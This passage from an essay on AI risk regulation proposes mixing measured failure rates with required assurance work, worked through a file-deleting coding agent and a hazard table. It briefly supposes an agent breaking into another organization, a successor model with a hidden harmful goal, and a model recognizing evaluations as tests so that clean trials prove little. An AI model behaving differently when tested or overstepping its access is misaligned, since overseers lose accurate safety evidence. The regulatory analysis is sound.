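A regulator can use different methods for different hazards. The Department of Defense already uses failure probabilities for hardware and required assurance work for software. A similar rule for AI would use probabilities where data support them and require assurance work elsewhere.

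Ziosi and colleagues argue that one method is unlikely to suit every AI risk. Harms such as discrimination are hard to express as a single estimate. Established risk standards allow assessors to describe risks in words or numbers, and a risk can have more than one value.

The rule would need a test for when a number is good enough. A developer might be allowed to rely on one if:

- it comes from a count of real events or realistic trials, and the report states the conditions
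- the upper end of the plausible range, and not only the best guess, is below the limit
- an outsider has checked that someone would have noticed the failures
- the developer recalculates it when the model, its tools or its users change.

Take a coding agent that sometimes deletes customers' files by mistake. If it has done so 40 times in 2 million tasks, the rate is 1 in 50,000. At 10 million tasks a year, the developer can expect

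10,000,000 ÷ 50,000 = 200 deletions.

Unlike a fixed list of tasks, an estimate of how often failures happen lets a developer judge which safeguards are worth buying. If there are about 200 incidents a year and each costs $2,000 to repair, the yearly damage is about $400,000. A $50,000 backup system that restores most of the lost files is then clearly worth buying, but paying people $5 million a year to approve every command is not, at least for this hazard.

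The same agent might break into another organization. The developer can't infer from a few known cases how often a new model will do this, so the matrix would set the minimum work. The developer could still estimate the risk to decide what to do first.

| Hazard | Numbers only | Required work only | Mixed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent deletes customers' files | Works well | May require too much or too little | Use the measured rate |
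| Criminals use a model for ransomware | Depends heavily on expert judgment | Sets a minimum but no priorities | Required work, with estimates to set priorities |
| Successor model acquires a hidden harmful goal | Has no record to use | Sets a minimum, with some tasks impossible | Required work, and a decision about what remains |

As an additional safeguard, the requirement could let estimates based on judgment add work but never reduce it, which only a number that passed the test above could do. In the example with two hazards, an expert estimate of 1 in 100 could lead the developer to spend another $5 million on the likely hazard. The developer would still have to do the minimum work on the other hazard, even if an expert estimated its probability at 1 in 100,000. It would then spend $15 million instead of $10 million to protect against a badly wrong estimate.

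Developers would still have an incentive to argue that their data meet the standard. A company might report 10 million clean trials, which prove little if the model recognized most of them as tests. A mixed rule moves part of the dispute from the size of the risk to the quality of the data. That dispute is easier to settle, because a regulator can ask for the records, run its own trials and reject the company's estimate if the results don't match.
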